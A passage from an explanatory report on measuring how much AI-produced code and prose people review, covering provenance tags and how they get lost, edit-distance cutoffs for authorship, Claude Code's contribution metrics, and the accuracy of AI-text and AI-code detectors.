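Signing a provenance record doesn't make its tags accurate. In the guide's example, the build script collects the Assisted-by lines from the commits and writes an empty list if it finds none. If a developer used an AI tool but forgot the tag, the signed, tamper-resistant record will contain an empty list, which an auditor could easily take as proof that no AI was involved.

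A better design keeps approval separate from authorship. *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft format for signed records of AI-written code, has one field that classes authorship as human, AI-assisted or AI-autonomous, and another for the human share of the work. It treats human approval as separate information. An organisation with records like these could count AI-produced outputs and approved outputs without inferring either number from the other. It would still have to find out whether an output's approver had also written part of it.

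### Labels on documents and images

Outside software development, the main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Programs that follow it attach a signed manifest to a file. The manifest can list the actions that produced the file, such as creating or editing it, and give a source type for them. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains the vocabulary of source types.

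IPTC's source type for media that a generative model created is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". For work that combines such material with other content, such as a photograph in which AI has filled in part of the background, it is "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia". For media that a person has changed with non-generative tools, it is "humanEdits". A single term doesn't show who worked first, but a list of actions can, because a manifest may record that a model created an image and that a person then retouched it. The source type doesn't show whether anyone checked the content.

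IBM's AI attribution statement is a short line in which authors report the proportion of AI work, the kind of contribution and, separately, whether a person reviewed the AI's part. An author could therefore declare a text to be mostly AI-written and unreviewed, which neither "Generated-by" nor "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" can express. The statement is still self-reported, and the reviewer may be the author.

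The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach, in that human review can remove the need for a label. Article 50(4) requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date.

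The exemption makes some sense for readers, since somebody has checked the text and will answer for it, but it badly distorts an oversight count based on labels. Suppose a publisher issues 500 AI-written articles on public affairs in a month. Editors review 400 of them, which the publisher leaves unlabelled under the exemption, and only the other 100 carry the label.

| What the publisher counts | Reviewed | Total | Coverage |
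|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-written articles | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| Only labelled articles | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The 400 reviewed articles are now missing from both the numerator and the denominator. If the publisher also treats unlabelled articles as human-written, it counts these 400 as human work. The distortion is smaller if the publisher voluntarily labels some reviewed articles. With 200 of the 400 labelled, coverage would be 200/300, or 67%, and the figure would depend mainly on the publisher's labelling habits.

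The European Commission has also drafted a voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content. The first draft, from December 2025, asked organisations that rely on the exemption to document their review. If publishers keep these documents, they are a far better basis for measuring coverage than the public labels. The documents would also need to include unreviewed texts, because counting only reviewed texts would always give 100% coverage.

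### How records go missing

Some records disappear because of ordinary maintenance. A formatter, a program that tidies the layout of code, can change hundreds of lines in a file. The formatting commit then becomes the latest change to each of those lines, so an Agent Trace lookup leads there instead of to the AI system's work. Git AI keeps its attributions through formatting, but it loses track when someone renames a file with Git's own rename command or a team rewrites its whole history in bulk.

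When developers squash-merge on a website such as GitHub, the merge happens on the website's servers, so Git AI, which runs on the developer's machine, can't carry the notes across. To keep them, a team has to add a free automation to its project or buy the commercial version. Git AI's *Changelog* reports that squash merges and rebases dropped authorship notes or attached them wrongly for several teams, and that these problems have since been fixed.

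Manual tags can become misleading when commits are squashed, because one new message can replace all the originals. Suppose ten commits are squashed and an AI system wrote one of them. If the new message omits the tag, the whole change looks human-written, and if it keeps the tag, the code from all ten commits looks AI-assisted.

Git AI depends on hooks in the agents it supports, on computers where it is installed, so work done elsewhere may have no record. If a developer asks a chatbot for a function in her web browser and pastes the answer into a file, no hook reports it, and the lines can end up labeled as human or unknown. Records can also be lost between machines. In very large projects with about a thousand commits an hour, some users' notes never reached the shared repository, so the Git AI project built a separate storage system.

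The most worrying failures are silent. Agents' makers keep changing their software, and Git AI has to recognise each new format. According to its changelog, updates to Copilot, Codex and Cursor each "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI caught up. Git AI's *Usage, Analyze (beta), and More Durable Attribution* (2026) dates the release with these fixes to July 2026. An earlier bug counted some lines that AI had written between its other edits as human. The team deserves credit for publishing these problems, but fixing the tool doesn't by itself repair the records of commits it had already missed.

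Another weakness of manual tags is that people can leave them out. A kernel patch, *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, warned contributors that omitting the tag might hinder acceptance of their work, though It's FOSS reports that the policy's author never committed to enforcing it. A later proposal, recorded by the kernel's testing service syzbot, would remove the requirement from the submission guide.

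Contributors who want quick approval also have an incentive to leave the tag off. In an earlier version of his proposal, Brauner described the tag as a "careful review" signal for maintainers who want to pay special attention to AI-generated work. If maintainers act on that signal, tagged patches get the closest scrutiny, and coverage calculated from those patches alone overstates how well people check AI work in general.

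### Why a missing tag doesn't mean human

An output can lack a tag because a person wrote it, or because the tool wasn't installed, the contributor forgot or a merge destroyed the record. Treating all untagged work as human-written makes an organisation with poor records appear to use little AI, and a team that removed its tracking tool would have an AI total of zero. The method is tempting because it gives every output a class without further investigation.

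Suppose an organisation has tagged 90 of its 200 outputs as AI-produced and 30 as human-written, leaving 80 untagged. People reviewed 63 of the AI-tagged outputs and 16 of the untagged ones. If the organisation counts the untagged outputs as human, it reports a review rate for AI work of 63/90, or 70%.

The true figure depends on what the untagged outputs are. Coverage is lowest if AI produced the 64 that nobody reviewed and people wrote the 16 that somebody did, giving 63/154, or 41%. It is highest if the reverse is true, giving 79/106, or 75%. If AI produced all 80, coverage is 79/170, or 46%. In general, with *A* tagged AI outputs of which people reviewed *R*, and *U* untagged outputs of which people reviewed *V*, coverage lies between

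R / (A + U − V) and (R + V) / (A + V)

The range assumes that the existing tags are correct, so false tags like the VS Code ones would widen it further. The organisation's 70% is within the range, but the range extends much further below 70% than above it.

The extremes are unlikely. Someone who knows the team might reasonably guess that most of the untagged work is human, but that guess is much less safe in a company where AI writes most of the code than it may have been in 2023. The untagged remainder in such a company, like the 20% at Anthropic, includes any AI work the tools failed to record.

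Better records narrow the range more than any argument about how to guess who produced the untagged outputs. If only 10 outputs in the example had lacked a tag, with 2 of them reviewed, coverage would lie between 64% and 71%. The most direct way to reduce the number of untagged outputs is to tag human work as well as AI work. Git AI has started to do this with an extension for the Visual Studio editor that records people's edits as their own, so a line with no record can be identified as unknown. Where nobody kept a record, an organisation can only estimate who wrote the work.

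## Measuring how much was edited and where to draw the line

A complete record can show that a person changed an AI draft without showing whether she fixed a comma or rewrote most of it. An organisation that wants to treat those cases differently has to measure the editing. It may also want a cutoff, an amount of editing beyond which an output moves from one authorship class to another. Some widely used tools and surveys already apply cutoffs, often where readers of the final statistic would never see them.

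### Counting the edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The usual version counts single characters and is named after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965.

A program finds the distance by starting from the beginnings of the two texts and working forward. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first *i* characters of the old text and the first *j* characters of the new one. Reducing *i* characters to nothing takes *i* deletions, and building *j* characters from nothing takes *j* insertions, so

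D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

Every other value follows from three values that the program already has:

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

The first option deletes a character of the old text, and the second inserts a character of the new one. The third pairs the two current characters, where *c* is 0 if they match and 1 if the program must substitute one for the other. Here is the full table for correcting "form" to "from".

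| | (nothing) | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The distance is 2, the number in the bottom right corner. The correction takes two edits because the definition has no operation for swapping two letters, though a typist would call this one mistake.

A raw count is hard to interpret without the length of the text, since 50 edits could replace a short email but would barely change a manual. The usual remedy is to divide the distance by the length of the longer text. The distance can never exceed that length, so the result lies between 0% and 100%.

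### Two edits that the count ranks the wrong way round

Suppose an AI system writes the line `if balance < limit:` and a person changes it to `if balance <= limit:`. She has inserted one character into a line that is now 20 characters long, so the normalised distance is 5%. The program now behaves differently for every account whose balance equals the limit.

Suppose the AI system also writes `t = a*r`, and she changes it to `total = amount * rate`. All seven original characters remain in the same order, so the change takes 14 insertions, the fewest possible because the new line is 14 characters longer. The distance is 14/21, or 67%, but the program does exactly what it did before, as long as she also renames the variables everywhere else.

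Any cutoff between 5% and 67% would therefore assign the harmless edit to the human and leave the consequential one with the AI. Changing the unit doesn't help much. Instead of characters, a tool could count tokens, which are the names, operators and punctuation marks in a line of code, or whole lines, as Git's comparisons do by default.

| Unit | Changing `<` to `<=` | Renaming the variables |
|---|---|---|
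| Characters | 1 of 20 (5%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Tokens | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Lines | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Prose has the same problem. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, gives the example of a laboratory report in which "273 K" should read "298 K". The correction changes 2 of the sentence's 74 characters, or less than 3%, but whoever makes it may have to check the laboratory records. In the engineer's note about the failed training run, the AI system made a true sentence false by deleting 2 of 33 words.

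For code, a tool can compare structure instead of text. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) uses a structural definition of a change that ignores names, values and formatting. Under that definition, the renaming doesn't count as a change, but replacing one comparison operator with another should. The definition also misses some important edits, such as a person correcting a time limit from 30 seconds to 300, because only a value changes.

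### What remains and what was added

A single percentage also mixes up two things that an oversight count should keep apart, which are how much of the AI's draft survives and how much of the final text is new. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, measured them separately:

AI code remaining = 1 − (deletions + substitutions) / length of the AI draft

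developer-added code = insertions / length of the final code

For the renamed line, 100% of the AI's draft remains and 67% of the final line is the developer's addition. (The 100% is partly luck, because "total" happens to contain a "t". Had the AI system called the variable `x`, the figure would be 86%.)

The separation matters most when people add material without touching what the AI wrote. Suppose an AI system drafts a 1,000-word report and a person appends 600 words of background. The word-level normalised distance is 600/1,600, or 37.5%, which is above a cutoff of 20% or 33%. The report would drop out of the AI total even though everything the AI system wrote is unchanged and perhaps unread. Anyone could remove a document from the total by padding it. A cutoff on the share of the AI's text that remains doesn't have this loophole, so it is the better measure for oversight, although it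 still counts a reworded sentence as gone even when the AI's claim survives.

### Moving text around

Researchers in machine translation faced the measurement problem long before chatbots, because people have to correct what translation systems produce. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, proposed a measure that counts words and treats a move as a single edit:

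translation edit rate = number of edits / average number of words in the reference translations

An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one word, or the shift of a run of words of any length over any distance. In one example, the reference translation has "Saudi Arabia denied this week" where the system's output has "this week the Saudis denied", and the output also omits the word "American". Moving "this week" is one edit, changing "the Saudis" to "Saudi Arabia" is two, and restoring "American" is one. That makes 4 edits against a reference of 13 words, or 31%. If shifts were not allowed, the correction would take 6 edits, or 46%.

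Even 31% seems harsh for a sentence that is fluent and nearly right, because the reference is just one of many good translations and the rate counts every difference in wording as an error. Snover and colleagues therefore had people edit the system's output until it was fluent and had the right meaning, and then measured the distance to that edited version. They call this the human-targeted rate. Across 100 sentences translated from Arabic by two systems, the average rate fell from 49.6% against the closest of four existing translations to 33.5% against the edited version. So about a third of what the plain rate counted as error was only a different choice of words.

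An organisation measuring mixed work should likewise compare the AI draft with the version a person made from it, never with a separate text on the same subject. The result also depends on who does the editing. The study's researchers coached their annotators to keep changes to a minimum, and report that the rates are much higher without that instruction. Two people can fix the same fault with very different amounts of rewriting, so a cutoff could put the same AI draft in different classes depending on who corrected it.

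Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, take moves further with a method from file compression. The compression algorithm reads a text from left to right and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase is the longest stretch that has already appeared earlier, or a single character if nothing matches. Repetitive text needs few phrases. The distance from an old text S to a new text T is the number of extra phrases that T requires once the algorithm has seen S:

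d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S)

Here LZ is the number of phrases and the bar is a separator between the two texts. Take "abcdefgh" and swap its halves to get "efghabcd". The first text needs eight phrases, one for each new letter. Adding the second needs three more (the separator, "efgh" and "abcd"), so the distance is 3. Ordinary edit distance is 8, since every letter is in the wrong place. If the halves were 500-character paragraphs, the ordinary distance would be hundreds of edits, while the compression distance would stay at about 3. The compression distance is closer to what the editor did, which was to cut and paste once.

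### How well the distances track editing work

Devatine and Abraham tested how well their measure, a compression distance, tracks the time people spend editing. They had an AI model answer 200 accounting questions in French without access to the relevant expert knowledge. Four accounting experts then each corrected all 200 answers, with a reference text for each question, which produced 800 timed edits. The compression distance had a correlation of 0.81 with editing time, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for ordinary edit distance.

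That comparison overstates the new measure's advantage. The 0.81 comes from a calculation that adds the expert reference text to the AI's answer, so pasting a passage from the reference barely counts as editing. With the reference text included in the same way, ordinary edit distance scored 0.59. Without it, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.71 for the new measure and 0.68 for edit distance. The advantage seems to come mostly from detecting copied passages, and an organisation would get it only by keeping the documents that its editors copied from.

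The same paper includes a test on 1,047 passages of machine translation that five professionals had corrected. The two measures tied, each with correlations with editing time between 0.55 and 0.73. Devatine and Abraham suggest that the measures tied because the translators' software didn't support moving blocks of text.

Later work supports the more modest reading. Fang and colleagues used logs of people revising AI suggestions as they wrote, and found that ordinary edit distance correlated with editing time at 0.587 and the compression distance at 0.582. Their own measure, which gives more weight to edits that demand more thought, such as correcting a fact or reversing a causal claim, reached 0.686. But an AI model judges how demanding each edit was, so replacing the model could change an organisation's statistics even if nobody worked differently.

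Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is Effort*, tested how well the number and type of edits and the length of sentences predict the time spent correcting grammar. Eight professional editors corrected 5,789 English sentences in three versions, the original and the output of two correction tools. The best correlation was 0.565, which accounts for about a third of the variation in time. Paraphrasing and punctuation changes had the largest effects. Deciding whether a sentence needed correcting also took time, which an edit count misses because a sentence that an editor reads closely and leaves alone has an edit distance of zero.

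All of these studies use time as the test, which is a reasonable proxy for effort but a poor one for authorship. The person who changed `<` to `<=` may have spent an hour finding the fault, but the AI system still wrote the other 19 characters. So none of this evidence identifies the percentage at which AI work becomes human work. It does support using ordinary edit distance as a rough description of how much editing took place, since more elaborate measures do only a little better unless an organisation keeps much more data.

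### How Claude Code draws the line

Anthropic offers business customers of Claude Code a dashboard of "contribution metrics", which estimates how much of their merged code the tool helped to write. The metrics come from matching after the fact, so they don't depend on anyone adding a tag. When a team merges a pull request on GitHub, the system goes through the following steps, according to Anthropic's documentation:

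1. It extracts the lines that the pull request added.
2. It looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it.
3. It compares the added lines with what Claude Code wrote in those sessions, using several matching strategies.
4. It totals the lines that Claude Code helped to write and the lines overall.

Before comparing lines, the system trims spaces at the ends, collapses multiple spaces into one, standardises quotation marks and converts everything to lower case. It counts only "effective" lines, those with more than three characters after this normalisation, and skips lines that contain only brackets or trivial punctuation. It also leaves out lock files, generated code, build directories, recorded test data and any line over 1,000 characters.

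According to the notes at the end of the documentation, Claude Code isn't credited with code that developers have "substantially rewritten", with a difference of more than 20%. The documentation doesn't define the 20% further, so it could be measured in characters or words, and over a line or a larger block. If it's measured in characters within each line, Claude Code keeps the credit for the `<=` line, which changed by 5%, and loses it for the renamed variables, where the change was 67%.

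The other rules can raise or lower the tool's count. Normalisation can raise it by removing differences in capitalisation and indentation before the comparison, though either can matter in a program. The time window can lower it, because if a feature takes five weeks to finish, the code from the first two weeks is too old to match. The window's two extra days after the merge are presumably there for records that arrive late, since a session after the merge can't have written the merged code. The system also ignores which branch, or parallel copy of the project, a pull request came from, so a session on one branch can match code that a developer merged from another.

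The rule for whole pull requests is far looser. One line written with Claude Code is enough to put a pull request in the category "PRs with CC", and GitHub then shows it with the label "claude-code-assisted". A pull request with 500 effective lines, one of them written by Claude Code, adds 1 to the line count. It also adds 1 to the pull request count, as does a pull request written entirely by Claude Code.

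If a developer reworks every one of Claude Code's lines by more than 20%, no credited line is left, and the whole pull request should move to "PRs without CC". That category also includes work by people, work by other companies' AI tools, and Claude Code's own work outside the window, so it is closer to unknown origin than to human-written. The dashboard also doesn't cover customers who have opted out of data retention, and it can't match code on GitHub's self-hosted version.

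Anthropic describes these metrics as "deliberately conservative" and as an underestimate of the tool's real impact. That description fits the line count well but the pull request count less well, because a pull request would count in full even if the system attributed only one line in 500 to Claude Code with high confidence. A third figure, "lines of code accepted", is looser still, since it counts the lines that users accepted during their sessions, including any they later deleted.

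### A cutoff in words

In *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), the survey firm DX defines AI-authored code as code that AI generated "without major human rewrites". Developers at more than 400 companies estimated the share themselves, and their estimates averaged 51.9% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% in the first-quarter analysis.

The phrase leaves each respondent to decide what counts as a major rewrite. A developer who thinks in terms of logic would call the renamed variables minor, while one who thinks in terms of how much she typed would call them major. DX warns that fully autonomous work may go uncounted, and that developers may exaggerate if they think their employer rewards AI use. It treats the answers as estimates of how much work people hand to AI tools, not as measurements of code. The number is useful as such an estimate, but it can't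 serve as the denominator of review coverage because it doesn't identify any of the outputs that AI produced.

A verbal cutoff has one advantage over a percentage. A sensible person can apply it to meaning, and so can judge the `<=` edit to be tiny but important. A percentage also depends on the size of the whole change, while a person's judgement need not. DX reports that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines in the year to June 2026. Rewriting ten lines changes 23% of a 44-line pull request but 14% of a 72-line one, so a 20% cutoff for the whole change would move the smaller pull request out of the AI class and leave the larger one in.

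### Which mistake is safer

No cutoff will classify every output correctly, so an organisation has to choose which errors it would rather make, based on what the statistic is for.

When a company reports the share of code an AI tool wrote to show that the tool is worth its price, undercounting AI work is the cautious mistake. A strict cutoff attributes some of the tool's code to humans, so a sceptical finance director can treat the reported share as a minimum, and a higher true share would only strengthen the company's case. Anthropic chose to err in this direction with its Claude Code contribution metrics. Its announcement, *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, presents them as a way to measure the tool's effect on how fast a team works, and the documentation recommends them for demonstrating return on investment.

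Now suppose that the same company uses the same count to measure oversight. The AI total now represents the work that somebody should have checked. If a person edits an AI draft past the cutoff, it drops out of that total, and the statistics no longer show whether anyone reviewed it. If nobody did, the statistics miss that gap in oversight, and the edited draft can still contain the AI's mistakes.

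As the earlier example of a team with 120 AI-produced outputs showed, removing heavily rewritten work can move the percentage either way. Suppose people have reviewed *R* of *N* AI-drafted outputs, and the cutoff removes *m* of them, of which people had reviewed *r*. Coverage changes from

R / N to (R − r) / (N − m)

and it rises whenever r/m is lower than R/N, that is, whenever people had reviewed the removed outputs less often than the rest. With 40 drafts, 16 of them reviewed, coverage is 40%. If people rewrote 10 of the 40 heavily and reviewed only 2 of those 10, removing them raises coverage to 14/30, or 47%. The number of unreviewed AI drafts in the statistics drops from 24 to 16, and nobody has reviewed anything new.

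Removing heavily reworked drafts from the list of AI work would lower coverage if teams tend to send those drafts to a second reader because they were troublesome. It seems at least as likely that someone who has rewritten half a document considers it checked and doesn't ask a colleague to look, in which case removing them would raise coverage. Either way, the number of unreviewed AI drafts on the list can only fall or stay the same, so undercounting AI drafts is the less cautious mistake for oversight, even when it lowers the percentage.

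Counting everything AI touched can waste reviewers' time on trivial changes, and the extra outputs can inflate the percentage reviewed if people review them often, as the false AI tags from VS Code could have done. But unlike undercounting, overcounting can't leave an unreviewed AI output off the list. An organisation can address the inflated percentage by publishing the number of unreviewed outputs next to it, since adding well-reviewed human work to the list doesn't reduce that number.

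For the same reason, the one-line rule in Claude Code's dashboard is the better starting point for oversight, even though it is the weaker rule for claiming a benefit. A company that already has the dashboard would do better to take its AI total from the pull request label than from the line count, although the 20% rule has already excluded some of the work.

### One cutoff or several

Staff can apply a fixed cutoff without discussion, an auditor can check it, and a company that announces its cutoff in advance can't later pick the one that gives the best figure. A fixed cutoff also makes figures comparable between months, and between companies if they all use the same one.

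The last of these is harder than it looks, because the number is only one of several choices. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) tracked what happened to GitHub Copilot's suggestions after developers accepted them. At four moments, they counted the suggestions that were unchanged and those that were "mostly unchanged", meaning that their edit distance from the original was less than 33%. The table gives both counts as a share of accepted suggestions, averaged across about 2,000 developers.

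| Time after acceptance | Completely unchanged | Less than 33% changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

After ten minutes, 46% of the suggestions still counted as Copilot's under the stricter cutoff and 76% under the looser one. The timing of the measurement also matters, especially for the stricter count, which fell 18 percentage points in under ten minutes while the looser one fell 10. Two companies that both announce "a 33% cutoff" could measure at different times, in different units and with different normalisation, and publish very different figures.

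Rahman and colleagues tested how much such choices affect whether code from AI agents appears to be modified sooner after merging than code from people, a question on which published studies disagree. Using 854,139 lines from 215 projects, they ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying nine choices of method, including the unit, the definition of a change and the length of the observation period. For code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, the choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the direction depended on the choices. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 versions showed Devin's code being modified sooner when the analysis treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when it allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together.

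They study how much code survives, not review coverage, so their numbers don't carry over, but the method does. An organisation can calculate its figure at several cutoffs and publish all of them, so readers can see whether the choice of cutoff matters. For example, suppose that people edited 24 of the same 40 AI drafts by no more than 20%, 4 by between 20% and 33%, 2 by between 33% and 50%, and 10 by more than 50%.

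| Drafts leave the AI total above | AI total | Reviewed | Coverage | Unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% edited | 24 | 12 | 50% | 12 |
| 33% edited | 28 | 13 | 46% | 15 |
| 50% edited | 30 | 14 | 47% | 16 |
| No cutoff | 40 | 16 | 40% | 24 |

Moving the cutoff from 33% to 50% barely changes coverage, because few drafts fall between the two. Having a cutoff at all changes coverage much more.

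Real edits may well fall mostly at the two extremes. Liang and colleagues followed 5,831 accepted AI suggestions from 1,141 developers and found that most were either kept almost intact or removed altogether. In 36% of cases, developers added less than 5% of the final code. If whole outputs follow the same pattern, the choice between a 20% and a 33% threshold matters less than it seems to, and the main decision is how to count drafts that people rewrote almost entirely.

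There are two reasons to be cautious about that evidence. The suggestions were short, with a median of nine lines, and a long report gives a person many more chances to keep some parts and replace others. The researchers also discarded versions that had drifted too far from the original suggestion, unless the developer had deleted it entirely. They needed to do this to be sure they were still looking at the same piece of code, but it must have removed some heavy rewrites and made the middle of the range look emptier than it was.

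Several figures are harder to communicate than one, and hurried readers will pick whichever suits them. A reasonable compromise for oversight is to make the figure with no cutoff the headline, so that editing alone never removes an AI draft from the count, and to publish beside it the figures for two or three cutoffs that the organisation fixed before it saw the results. A team that rewrites AI drafts from top to bottom can then use these to explain why the headline understates its contribution. This requires keeping the AI draft and the finished text of each output, along with the edit distance between them, its unit and normalisation, and when it was measured. An auditor with both texts can recalculate the distance by any method, which she can't do if she has only the class that the cutoff produced. If a company has discarded the AI draft, she can only guess from the finished text, which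 gets harder the more a person has edited it.

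## Estimating authorship when no record exists

Without a provenance tag or a saved draft, an organisation has to infer who wrote an output from the remaining evidence. For code, some of this is in the change history. Bodkin and colleagues searched pull requests for the email addresses and footers that coding agents add to commits, and for accounts that belong to agents. Their search misses suggestions that a developer accepts in her editor, and agent work that she commits under her own name. Working habits can still reveal an agent. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) identifies agents from features of their commits and pull requests, and reports that their commit messages are more distinctive than their code.

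When the history shows nothing, only the finished work is left, and the organisation can run it through a detector.

### What a detector does

A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that AI produced a text or piece of code. The user chooses a threshold, and the detector labels everything that scores above it as AI. A lower threshold catches more AI work but also mislabels more human work.

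Some detectors score how predictable a text is to a language model, on the assumption that AI writing is more predictable than human writing. Others learn from labelled examples. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, combine the two ideas for code. They tuned one copy of a small language model on AI-written files and another on human-written files, and compared the probability that each copy gives to each token:

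token score = log(probability in the AI-tuned copy) − log(probability in the human-tuned copy)

A positive score means the token fits AI-written code better than human-written code. The subtraction cancels out tokens that are predictable whoever writes them, such as a closing bracket.

Mixed work is hard for detectors because a score for a whole file averages a short AI passage with the human code around it. The passage is also weaker evidence than a whole AI-written file, since an AI system that fills a gap in someone's code copies that person's naming and layout. Xu and colleagues measured the effect with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI item above a random human one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The strongest trained detector they compared with their own scored at least 0.945 when AI had written the whole file, but 0.647 when AI had reworked parts of a human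 file and 0.565 when AI had filled in parts of one.

### Finding AI lines in human code

Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) built a test set of mixed human and AI code in *HybridCodeAuthorship*. They started with Python files from a collection released in 2019, before AI coding assistants. An AI model chose parts of each file, replaced them with comments describing what the code should do, and wrote new code to match the comments. The researchers asked for 10% to 100% of the code to be replaced, repeated the process with three AI models, and left a random tenth of the files unchanged. The test set has 10,488 files and 2.8 million lines, 17% of them AI-written.

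They then ran two existing detectors. The better one, AIGCode Detector, had a best F1 score of 0.56 for single lines and 0.48 for chunks (consecutive lines by the same author). Both scores were for "trivial" lines, such as comments and lone brackets, in code by one of the three models. On lines with real content, the best scores were 0.53 and 0.44.

Even these figures probably overstate the detector's performance. Its precision and recall on the chunk task were 0.54 and 0.56. An ordinary F1 score always lies between precision and recall, so the F1 score of 0.48 must be an average of several F1 scores, most likely one for human code and one for AI code. A program that labelled every line human would score about 0.45 on this dataset with that kind of average.

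The other detector, DroidDetect, labelled almost everything as AI. On the lines with real content from the same model, it found 99% of the AI lines, but only 27% of the lines it flagged were AI-written. A company that used it to count AI lines would report nearly four times the true number.

Xu and colleagues' newer detector scored 0.625 by line on the same files. They describe this as an ordinary F1 score, so it may not be comparable with the 0.56. The detector's AUROC was 0.589 for lines, not far above chance, and 0.786 for whole files. With a threshold that flags 1% of human files, it would find only 19% of the files containing AI code.

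AI code may be harder to detect in the test than in much current work. Half of the test's AI passages are at most two lines long, similar to the small suggestions a developer accepts. Coding agents often write whole functions or files, which are easier to detect. But an AI system also makes short changes when it tidies a person's code, so the test is a fair guide to that kind of mixed work.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether the detector is judging files or lines. On 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, Xu and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of files but 17% of lines. At that rate, it would flag about 17,000 lines in a team's 100,000 lines of purely human code.

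### Prose that AI has edited

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared about 5,000 human-written English texts with 39,916 AI-generated and 273,420 AI-edited texts. To produce the edited texts, three AI models revised 980 human documents under 31 instructions, such as fixing the grammar or adding detail. The researchers measured the size of each revision by normalised edit distance in words.

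One study tested two kinds of detector. The first is a simple statistical model that uses 14 features of style, including vocabulary variety, sentence length and punctuation. The second is EditLens, a neural network that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how much AI was involved.

AI-generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text in almost every setting. AI editing barely increased that variety but left other traces. As a result, the style model separated edited text from generated text well (AUROC 0.98) but was much worse at separating edited text from human text (0.80). The larger version of EditLens was better at separating edited text from human text (0.97) than from generated text (0.85).

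The amount of editing made a large difference to detection rates. The table shows the share of AI-edited texts that each detector classified as edited rather than human-written.

| Share of the text that AI changed | Style model | EditLens (larger version) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 68.0% | 46.8% |
| 20–40% | 80.5% | 88.0% |
| 40–60% | 87.0% | 96.1% |
| 60–80% | 89.2% | 98.9% |
| Over 80% | 81.3% | 97.5% |

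EditLens missed more than half of the lightly edited texts. The style model caught more of them, but only at a threshold that also flags many human texts. When the style model is limited to flagging at most 5% of human texts, it catches 34% of AI-edited texts overall, while EditLens catches 91%.

An average over the whole collection hides the problem with light editing, because only 2% of the edited texts had changed by 20% or less, and about half had changed by 60–80%. Many people at work ask an AI system only to correct their spelling and grammar. EditLens classified 42% of the texts edited with that instruction as human.

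### AI text that a person has edited

All of Shan and colleagues' edited texts are human drafts that AI revised. For an oversight count, the more common worry is an AI draft that a person revised. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds.

For each word, their detector estimates the probability *q* that AI edited it and the size *μ* of the change if so. The word's score is *q* × *μ*, and the text's score is the average over all words. To train the detector, the researchers aligned human originals with their AI-edited versions. The target was 0 for words AI had kept, 1 for words it had inserted, and a value in between for replacements, depending on how much the meaning had changed. After training, the detector needs only the finished text. On new texts, its AUROC for identifying edited words was 0.885.

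Like labels on finished text, these scores miss deletions, such as the one that made the engineer's note about the failed training run false.

Bao and colleagues then checked how the score for a whole text changes when different editors work on it. These figures are for the version they trained only on human and AI-edited text.

| Starting text | Editor | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | AI | +0.063 to +0.158, depending on the model and instruction |
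| AI-written | Expert human editors | −0.070 |
| AI-written | Professional writers | −0.192 |
| Human-written | Human | Almost none (0.01087 to 0.01089) |

The score generally moves in the expected direction, and ordinary human revision does not register as AI editing. However, expert editing failed to lower the score in about a third of cases.

A score that falls under human editing is only partly useful for oversight. In the test with professional writers, scores fell by 0.309 for the passages they had changed, but also by 0.106 for the passages they had left alone. The AI system wrote every word of those untouched passages, which are the riskier ones. A single score for the text also doesn't show who drafted it, because a polished human draft and a heavily rewritten AI draft can get the same score.

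Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, looked at what human editing does to a detector's label. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three research abstracts each, with a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some abstracts were the published originals, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written the others. The researchers told some participants where their abstracts came from. This is how many characters participants changed on average:

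| Source of the abstract | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 310 | 248 |
| AI | 245 | 211 |

Disclosure reduced editing of the human abstracts. The smaller drop for AI abstracts could easily be chance (p = 0.176).

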